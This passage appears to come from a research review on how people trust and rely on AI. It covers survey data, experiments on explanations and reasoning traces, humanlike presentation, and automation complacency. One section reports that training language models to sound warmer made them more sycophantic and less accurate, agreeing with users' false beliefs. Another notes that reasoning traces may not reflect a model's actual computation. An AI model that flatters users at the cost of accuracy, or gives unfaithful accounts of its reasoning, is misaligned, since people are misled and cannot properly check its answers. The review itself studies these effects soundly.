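| At least somewhat confident that AI information is reliable and factual (AP-NORC) | 35% (2024) | 50% |
| Not very or not at all confident that it is (AP-NORC) | 64% (2024) | 49% |
| At least "quite a bit" of confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew) | 8% (2024) | 8% |
| AI will do more to hurt than to help society over the next ten years (AP-NORC) | 44% (2025) | 52% |

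As AI improved, Americans became more confident in the information it gave them and more worried about its future effects, but their confidence in the companies developing it did not rise. A survey that asked only about "trust in AI" could have found a rise or a fall, depending on which of the three respondents had in mind. Even after confidence in the information rose, about half the public remained doubtful, and only 9 per cent were extremely or very confident.

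Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) compares countries by trust in AI and by the share of workers who intentionally use it. India and Nigeria rank highest on both measures, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic score low on both. Many of the same AI products are available in all these countries, so the gap probably has more to do with the people and their circumstances than with the systems' capability. The comparison can't show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust.

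Surveys of software developers seem at first to show trust falling as AI gets better. According to *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 62 per cent in 2024 to 79 per cent in 2025, while the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 72 to about 60 per cent. ADTmag (2026), a trade publication, reports that in the 2025 survey 46 per cent of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent trusted it.

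But some of the apparent fall in trust came from a change in the questionnaire. As Stack Overflow acknowledges, the 2025 survey added a neutral option, which drew answers away from the others. Favourable views also stopped falling. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) puts the favourable share at 62 per cent overall and 71 per cent among daily users. Daily use may improve people's opinion of the tools, but people who dislike them may also use them less.

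Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announces that 87 per cent of developers now have some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31 per cent the year before. This is not a like-for-like comparison, because the answer options changed completely. Respondents now chose between these statements:

| How far developers trust AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
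| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87 per cent is the total share of people who trust AI under some condition. But someone who trusts an answer only when they can easily verify it is hardly trusting the AI, since trust matters most when the outcome is uncertain. The same person could reasonably have said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy. The new question is more useful for judging safety because it is about when people rely on AI rather than how they feel about it. However, it doesn't show how often they check the answers.

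### What distrust of AI includes

Stated trust in AI can fall for reasons other than doubt about what it can do. When Pew Research Center asked people why they did not use chatbots, 60 per cent gave a lack of interest as a major reason, 54 per cent gave worries about their personal information, and 45 per cent gave inaccurate information. Making chatbots more accurate would address only the objection about inaccurate information.

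Other worries may grow because AI is getting better. Stanford HAI reports that 64 per cent of American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. People who fear that a system will replace them presumably think it can do much of their work. The 63 per cent who told Pew Research Center that AI is advancing too quickly are also unlikely to be complaining that it is incompetent. Worries about misinformation are harder to classify, because they could be about a chatbot's own mistakes, which better AI would reduce, or about convincing fakes that people make with AI, which better AI would make worse. In the AP-NORC poll, 34 per cent expected AI to make it harder to know what information about the government is true, and 22 per cent expected it to make this easier.

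People may also doubt their own ability to tell good output from bad. In an AP-NORC survey, only 20 per cent of Americans said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate. Given that difficulty, the rest could sensibly answer cautiously when asked whether they trust AI, even if they thought it was usually right.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more receptive to using it, although they rated it as less capable and less ethical. The researchers attribute this receptivity to a sense of magic, because people who don't know how AI works feel more awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. The link between knowing less and being more receptive was weaker for tasks that don't seem to need such qualities.

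This is the closest these findings come to people favouring AI that they consider less capable, but they weren't drawn to it because they rated it low. The people most open to using AI may also be the least equipped to spot its mistakes. Their enthusiasm could also fade after they see a simple error, which would fit the lower bids that Anthis and colleagues saw among people unfamiliar with AI. But people who have read little about AI may still understand it, and neither study followed people for long enough to show whether their enthusiasm lasts.

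## How opacity and explanations affect reliance

People who know little about AI can find it more appealing because it seems magical. Yet AI designers often assume that people distrust a system when they cannot see how it works, and will rely on it more sensibly once they can.

An AI system can be opaque in two ways. Users may be unable to follow how it gets from a question to an answer, or its output may not show how uncertain the answer is, so that a guess looks like a certainty. A weather app that gives a 30 per cent chance of rain is opaque only in the first way, because users can see the uncertainty but not how the forecast was made. A rule of thumb for pricing apartments, such as "add $350,000 for each bathroom", is opaque only in the second way, because users can follow the calculation but get no warning when the resulting price is absurd.

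### Seeing how a simple model works

The bathroom rule comes from a real study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people, across four experiments, to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some people had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the model's calculation, including how much it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its predicted price. The two models made nearly identical predictions, so the groups differed in how much they could see.

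In the first experiment, people who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what their model would predict. They also rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people with the hidden eight-fact model did. But they followed its predictions no more closely, and the difference in confidence did not appear again in the second experiment. In the third, people followed a hidden model about as closely as they followed the same predictions attributed to a human expert. Hiding a model's workings did little to reduce how closely people followed it, and on average they would have done better to follow it more closely.

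Seeing how the model calculated its prices didn't help people catch a large mistake either. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the calculation stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The same happened in the second and fourth experiments, but not in the third, where people had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

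Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms but did not explain the model. Estimates improved, and no significant difference remained between people who saw the model's workings and people who did not.

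The participants were members of the public using a simple model, and the effect appeared with apartments that the researchers had invented. An estate agent might well have noticed the bathrooms without help.

### Explanations that persuade

A formula describes how a model works in general, but an explanation of a single answer can point to the details that matter in that case. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of single answers with 1,626 people. Earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was much better than the people, so anything that made them agree with it more would have helped. In one of those studies, on fake reviews, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time.

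Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer. Because all these groups saw the confidence score, comparing them separates the effect of explanations from the effect of showing the AI's confidence.

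On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89 per cent of the time. With an explanation added, accuracy was 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks, even when a person had written them.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answer more often in both cases. On book reviews, however, explanations improved people's performance by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

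Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve. Everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence score, so the experiment can't show how much the scores helped.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason for these disappointing results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Accepting the answer takes no effort but risks a mistake that they might avoid by checking it or doing the task themselves. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to change that choice. If reading the explanation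 takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the answer.

In a simple version of this argument, a person checks when

pL > c

where p is the chance, as they see it, that the AI is wrong, L is what a wrong answer would cost them, and c is the cost of checking. (This assumes that a check always finds the mistake.) Suppose someone thinks the AI is wrong one time in five. If a wrong answer would cost them 50 cents, a check is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If it would cost them 1 cent, a check is worth only a fifth of a cent.

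Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes. It made no difference in the smallest, as the researchers had predicted, because people could easily solve those mazes themselves. The researchers had also expected a benefit in medium-sized mazes but did not find one. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, presumably because following them on the maze was tedious. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

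In an exploratory test, the route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and the colour change made the mistake very easy to see. Still, the result suggests that people don't accept an answer merely because it comes with an explanation.

The argument about effort fits the earlier experiments fairly well. People took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighting a few words could not save them much work. The apartment model's calculation gave people more to read without drawing their attention to the extra bathrooms.

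But mazes are unusually easy to check, because anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a route that exposed the mistake. A language model's explanation of a wrong diagnosis may contain no visible flaw, so a patient could read it carefully and still be misled. People are more likely to check an answer when checking is easier, but checking works only if the explanation reveals the mistake in a form they can recognise.

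### Reasoning traces

Many language models now write a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace may not accurately show how the model reached its answer, even though it looks as if it does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects the model's actual computation (faithfulness), whether people find it sensible (plausibility), and whether it helps them achieve their goals (utility). A plausible but unfaithful trace could give people unjustified confidence in an answer.

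Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed 125 high-school graduates difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve themselves. The acceptance rates below follow from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report:

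| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. But in their data, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only about 2. The one-sided argument fits their conclusion better, because it raised acceptance of both. People who saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but still accepted almost half of them. Each group had only 25 people, so each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, and gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance.

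Full traces may also be too much work to read outside an experiment. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* found that DeepSeek R1's traces demanded more mental effort and caused more frustration than summaries or explanations written afterwards. Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead, but in their own experiment the summary helped people less than the full trace did. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies the argument about the effort of checking to traces, proposing that checking one is practical only if its layout lets people find the important steps.

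Another approach is to show people an alternative answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people the two most likely answers from the language model GPT-5-mini, each with a brief explanation, on questions where the model's confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 per cent without help to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct advice. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, while the 5.3-point rise on questions it had got wrong was not statistically significant.

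### Judging answers by length, tone and speed

People who cannot check an answer may judge it by how it looks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read language models' answers with short explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

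When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model. People's estimates were higher for the right one only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but people reading the text picked up very little of it. On multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

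Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were also less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates followed the model's accuracy more closely.

However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Recognising a doubtful answer may be more useful to someone who can look up the correct one or ask an expert.

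The models in that study are now old. Honest wording also helps only if a model's confidence indicates how accurate it is. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. Using confidence to choose between a person's answer and the AI's answer raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent.

Fluency is harder to separate from length and tone, since long, confident answers usually read smoothly too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes earlier findings that wordiness and visual cues inflated trust, and that people often judged reasoning by how plausible it looked rather than whether it was correct.

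References to sources can also serve as a surface cue. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), naming sources raised trust more than other features did, but only on factual or technical questions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though they did little to support the answer. Citations make answers easier to check, but they may only reassure people who don't open them.

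More detailed evidence can lower trust. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 participants used a tool that linked a language model's claims about research papers to the supporting evidence. They reported trusting the model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

People also see faster answers as more confident. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), people watched a robot and another person choose which of two images contained a faint pattern, and rated how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. Ratings fell by 9.89 points for each extra unit of response time. The unit was probably a second, since the response times were based on human choices that took 0.2 to 3 seconds.

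Viewers rated a robot as more confident than a person (54.2 against 45.7), even though the two were equally fast and accurate. They also rated the robot as more trustworthy, although they knew nothing about how it made its choices. In a later experiment, people changed their own answers more often when an algorithm disagreed with them than when a person did. The overall difference in perceived confidence disappeared when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

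These impressions depend partly on how capable the AI seems. In another experiment, Colombatto and Fleming first showed people one algorithm that was right 79 per cent of the time and another that was right 54 per cent. Both then performed equally well, but people still judged the one that had started better to be more confident, at 58.9 against 55.1.

People tend to hesitate when they are unsure, so how quickly they answer is a reasonable clue to their confidence. Speed is a poor clue to a chatbot's confidence, because a chatbot may answer slowly when its servers are busy or when it is working through extra steps that improve the answer. These experiments used simple choices instead of conversations, so a chatbot's speed could have a larger or smaller effect.

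### Whether simpler systems earn better-calibrated trust

Making a system simple and transparent doesn't reliably lead people to trust it more or to calibrate their trust better. Calibration is more likely to improve when the system indicates uncertainty in the cases where it is less accurate, or when it makes its mistakes easy for users to recognise. A complicated system could do both, and simplicity doesn't guarantee either.

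A simple system has a clearer advantage before anyone uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew their model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they could tell which apartments it would overprice and designed their test cases accordingly. A developer could use the same knowledge to flag those apartments automatically, with a warning like the one that helped participants in the fourth experiment.

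## How humanlike presentation affects trust and checking

People may respond to how humanlike an AI seems, as well as to the length, speed and tone of its answers. Developers give AI systems names, voices and friendly manners, and have them speak in the first person and sometimes express feelings. These features encourage people to attribute human qualities to the systems, which is called anthropomorphism.

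Liking a humanlike system is different from trusting it or relying on it. Many experiments also change several features at once, which makes it hard to tell which one had an effect.

### Names, voices and bodies

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. People trusted the named car more than the unnamed self-driving one, by their own ratings and by behavioural and physiological measures. Both cars drove themselves the same way, so the extra trust came from the presentation. The study did not test the name, gender and voice separately, and it measured trust in the car's driving, not whether people would catch its mistakes.

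De Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, had participants take advice from a computer, an on-screen avatar or a person, and gradually made the advice less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser seemed more human. That fits the idea that one mistake makes a machine, but not a person, look faulty. Continuing to trust an adviser after an error is useful when the error is a fluke, but in this experiment the advice was getting worse, so people who kept trusting it were making a mistake.

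Some errors can make a robot more likeable. In *To Err Is Robot* (2017), Mirnig and colleagues had a small humanlike robot ask people questions and set them tasks with Lego bricks. People whose robot was programmed to make mistakes liked it significantly more than people whose robot made none, but the two groups' ratings of its intelligence did not differ significantly.

The study did not test whether people would rely on a less capable machine, though its results suggest they may prefer one. Participants had no advice to accept or reject, and the robot's mistakes in the Lego task did no harm. People may find a clumsy robot charming and still not want it to check their medicines. They can also rely on a robot without liking it. People in the smoke-filled corridor followed one that had just got lost, whether or not they liked it.

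### Machines, tools and companions

What people hear about a system can also affect how human it seems. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* tested this with three videos, each under five minutes long. The "machine" video explained how language models predict the next word, the "tool" video showed what they are useful for, and the "companion" video presented them as social partners. A fourth group watched no video.

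In the first experiment, 470 people rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The average rating was 2.76 out of 7 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Although people who watched the companion video saw more of a mind in the models, they trusted the models' outputs less than people who watched the tool video.

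The second experiment measured reliance. Some of the 604 participants first watched a video, and the others did not. They all then answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations were self-contradictory. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, and the figure barely changed with the video.

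The machine video did make people warier of answers that contradicted themselves. Its viewers agreed with 57 per cent of them, compared with 62 per cent across all groups. However, half of the self-contradictory answers were correct, so being warier wouldn't necessarily have helped people catch more errors. The video also taught people how the models work, which may have affected them more than the lack of humanlike language did.

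*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a search engine built on a language model expressed uncertainty in the first person. People said they trusted it less, and they agreed with its answers less often. A humanlike phrase such as "I'm not sure" can therefore reduce reliance, although the effect may come more from the admission of doubt than from the word "I".

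### Warmth and competence

Psychologists often describe first impressions of people in terms of warmth (does this person mean well?) and competence (can they do what they intend?). Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, applied these categories to chatbots. They instructed a language model, Gemini 2.0, to show low, medium or high warmth and competence when interacting with 58 people. For another 57 people, they varied the chatbot's cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling or, in a chatbot's case, appearing to share it).

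Participants chatted about biology, history, healthy living or relationships, and rated each version of the chatbot on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the ratings rose between the lowest and highest level of each quality:

| Quality | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | 2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No significant change |

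Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth mainly made a chatbot seem human, while competence mainly made it seem trustworthy. Appearing to share people's feelings also made the chatbot seem more human but didn't increase trust. These results count against the idea that people trust weaker AI more, at least when the weakness is obvious. However, a chatbot told to show little competence may also give worse answers, so participants could have been responding to answer quality as well as style. The study collected only ratings, which don't show whether anyone would have checked an answer.

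In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The chatbot suggested an answer to each, and half its suggestions were wrong. For some participants, it gave the same answers in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic together. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

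The chatbot's warmth did not significantly affect whether people checked its answers. Habit and general attitudes mattered far more. 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 for none. People who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check.

But when the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer (p = 0.030). Doubling the odds would mean that someone who accepted 40 per cent of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 57 per cent of the warm chatbot's.

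Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people more likely to agree with a chatbot, particularly when it is wrong. Their figures suggest a more general effect, because warmth raised the odds of agreeing with right answers almost as much as with wrong ones, though the result for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth also didn't significantly reduce participants' accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, possibly because each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

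The same three researchers got a different result in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting money aside for risks. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the dangers. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis, and in only some conversations did it use comparisons drawn from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

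Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than it did with the neutral assistant. Personal comparisons alone had a similar effect. An assistant that combined the two was about as persuasive as the neutral one. None of these differences detectably changed what people decided. In every group, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

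The tasks may explain the difference. The quiz questions had right answers that people could find, and some people may have relied on a friendly tone to choose an answer when their sources disagreed. The flood budget had no right answer, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and emojis looked like an attempt to persuade, or made the assistant seem less competent. Participants rated even the neutral chatbots above the middle of the warmth scale, so both studies tested the effect of adding praise and emojis to an already friendly manner rather than comparing warmth with coldness.

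In the flood experiment, people who thought the assistant was competent were more likely to follow its argument, but emotional trust did not significantly predict their decisions. If that holds more widely, a chatbot's friendliness itself matters less for safety than its effect on how competent the chatbot seems. Khadpe and colleagues' "toddler" bot sounded both warm and incompetent, so either could explain its appeal.

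### An AI with values

Some descriptions make an AI seem to have opinions of its own. For *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short pieces about themes such as a favourite food or festival. As they typed, the language model GPT-4o suggested how to continue. Before writing, some participants saw charts of the AI's "values", such as the importance it gave to family, work and religion. The researchers based these charts on the model's answers to questions from an international values survey.

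Reliance, measured as the share of the finished text that came from the AI, averaged 36 per cent among people who saw no charts and 24 per cent among those who saw them at the start. The essays of those who saw the charts at the start also resembled one another less. Two other groups answered the survey themselves before seeing the charts, and one of them saw its own answers alongside the AI's. Reliance was lower in these groups too, but not significantly. Across all three groups that saw charts, reliance was on average 20 per cent lower.

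The significant result is hard to interpret because the two groups differed in more than the charts they saw. People who saw no charts had answered the values survey before writing, while the group with the lowest reliance answered it afterwards, and thinking about their own values could have affected how people wrote. The fairer comparison is with people who answered the survey and then saw only the AI's values, and that difference was not significant.

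If the effect is real, it probably has little to do with the AI seeming human. People who learn that a writing assistant has its own outlook have a reason to doubt whether it will express theirs, and that doubt is about its aims rather than its competence. The experiment also can't show whether people caught more errors, because a sentence about a favourite festival has no right answer. Using fewer suggestions might make an essay more personal without making it more accurate.

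### Projection

Humanlike design may also change what people expect an AI to be good at. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, study what they call human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. They express it as a weighted average:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

Here λ is the strength of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose 80 per cent of people fail a problem but an AI fails it 20 per cent of the time. Someone with λ = 0.5 would expect the AI to fail it half the time.

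Projecting human abilities onto an AI also affects what people infer from its mistakes. Someone who can do hard sums can usually do easy ones, so a person who fails an easy sum is probably bad at arithmetic. The same inference can be badly wrong for an AI that occasionally slips on easy sums but does well on hard ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. It solved 82 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent for the average person, and did about equally well on the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard. Yet people expected it to do worse on the hard ones. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but people could make the same misjudgement wherever an AI's weaknesses differ from their own.

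In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should attempt a problem, and saw each time whether their choice succeeded. The AI was right 66 per cent of the time on both easy and hard problems. Humans were right 78 per cent of the time on easy problems and 23 per cent on hard ones, so the best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

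For half the participants, the AI had a name, its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the instructions described it as actively doing things. The rest used a "black box" that the instructions described impersonally. After 60 rounds, everyone chose who would attempt ten more problems of each kind:

| Final choice | Humanlike AI | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
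| Humans for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 55% | 73% |

Both differences were statistically significant. People who used the AI for everything could expect about 13.2 right answers out of 20, against 14.4 under the best policy. The loss is small, but the experiment is some of the clearest evidence that humanlike presentation can cause misplaced reliance, because it measured what people handed over to the AI in a task that had a best choice. The less humanlike version helped people see where the AI was better than a person and where it wasn't, without making them reject it altogether. They were therefore less likely to misjudge its error boundary, the line between what it gets right and wrong.

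Dreyfuss and Raux also looked for projection outside the laboratory, using Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey sometimes answers a different question from the one it was asked. They collected pairs of these real mistakes that parents had rated as equally useless, but in which one mistake was much more understandable than the other. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is a strange one.

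A group of 451 parents and expectant parents saw the understandable mistakes, and another 454 saw the strange ones. Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75 per cent larger after the strange mistakes. When offered a link either to Dewey or to parenting articles, 49 per cent chose Dewey after understandable mistakes and 39 per cent after strange ones. Only about 15 people (3.3 per cent) in the first group and 6 (1.3 per cent) in the second went on to use it.

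Parents had rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so people put off by a strange mistake may have rejected a helpful system. But a parent who saw only a few mistakes couldn't have known that most answers were useful, and it's reasonable to be wary of a chatbot that answers a question about car seats with advice on baby food. The experiment supports the idea that people judge an AI's mistakes by human standards. It didn't vary how humanlike Dewey seemed, so the evidence that humanlike design strengthens this habit comes from the mathematics experiment.

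These findings seem to conflict with *Almost Human*, where humanlike advisers kept people's trust for longer as their advice got worse. The reason may be that people forgive a humanlike adviser for mistakes a person might make, but lose faith in it when it does something no person would do. Testing this would require an experiment that varies both how humanlike the adviser seems and how strange its errors are.

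### Training a model to be warmer

The experiments with people mostly changed the system's manner while keeping its ability the same. Outside the laboratory, changing the manner may also change the ability. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained each of five language models on thousands of chatbot replies rewritten to sound warmer. The rewriting added empathy and informal, validating language, and was meant to leave the facts unchanged. They then tested the original and warmer models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

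On average, the warmer models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the original models. The gap was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. It widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. Agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

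Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth, rather than training in general, caused the damage. The warm models' replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in performance. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

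A developer could easily miss the damage, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and only the smallest did noticeably worse on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company might still be able to make a model both warm and accurate by training it to be kind and also rewarding it for correcting people. The researchers used a fairly simple method on models that are now old, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is uncertain.

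No people took part in these tests, but other research suggests that users may reward the behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic answers rated them higher quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced they were in the right.

A less reliable AI that earns trust through flattery is more worrying than a robot that earns it through clumsiness, because the flattering answer can itself be wrong. Suppose a neutral assistant gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and its user accepts 40 per cent of them, or 8. If a warmer version gives 27 wrong answers and the user accepts the same share, about 11 are accepted. If warmth also doubles the odds of accepting a wrong answer, as it roughly did in the quiz experiment, the number rises to about 15. The flood-barrier experiment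 suggests that warmth won't always make people more accepting, but even then the user would have more errors to catch.

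## Why people check a better AI less

A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but its users may also catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an AI gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and its users catch 15, so 5 get through. A better version gives only 10 wrong answers, but its users catch only 3, so 7 get through.

Checking a better AI less can be reasonable, because a check is worth less effort when errors are rarer. If a check is worth 10 cents when the AI is wrong one time in five, the same check is worth half a cent when the AI is wrong one time in 100. People who stop checking the more accurate AI may be using their time well. They are complacent if they underestimate how often it is wrong, or if they ignore the harm an error would do to somebody else.

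### What happens to people who only watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants, where automatic controllers took over the routine work and left operators to watch for faults and take control when something went wrong.

According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can copy out readings without taking them in.

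Operators who rarely control a plant also lose the skill to do it. They overshoot, then have to correct, and can't easily tell whether the trouble comes from the plant or from their own handling. They may not know the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived up to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what was happening, but an emergency allows no such preparation. It also demands more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

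Bainbridge also worried that the people supervising automatic plants had learned their skills by running plants manually, which their successors would never do. Something similar may be happening in recruitment. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI, and heard reports of fading skills, especially among junior staff. The recruiters believed they had the final say on candidates, but AI had often shaped the job requirements, the interview criteria and the summaries they relied on. A recruiter who reads only a summary of an interview can't notice what it leaves out. The study relied on the recruiters' own accounts and didn't test their skills.

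A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments supports part of Bainbridge's argument. The experiments compared systems that automated different amounts of a task, which could include gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (an average rank correlation of .51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when the system broke down and people had to take over (−.34).

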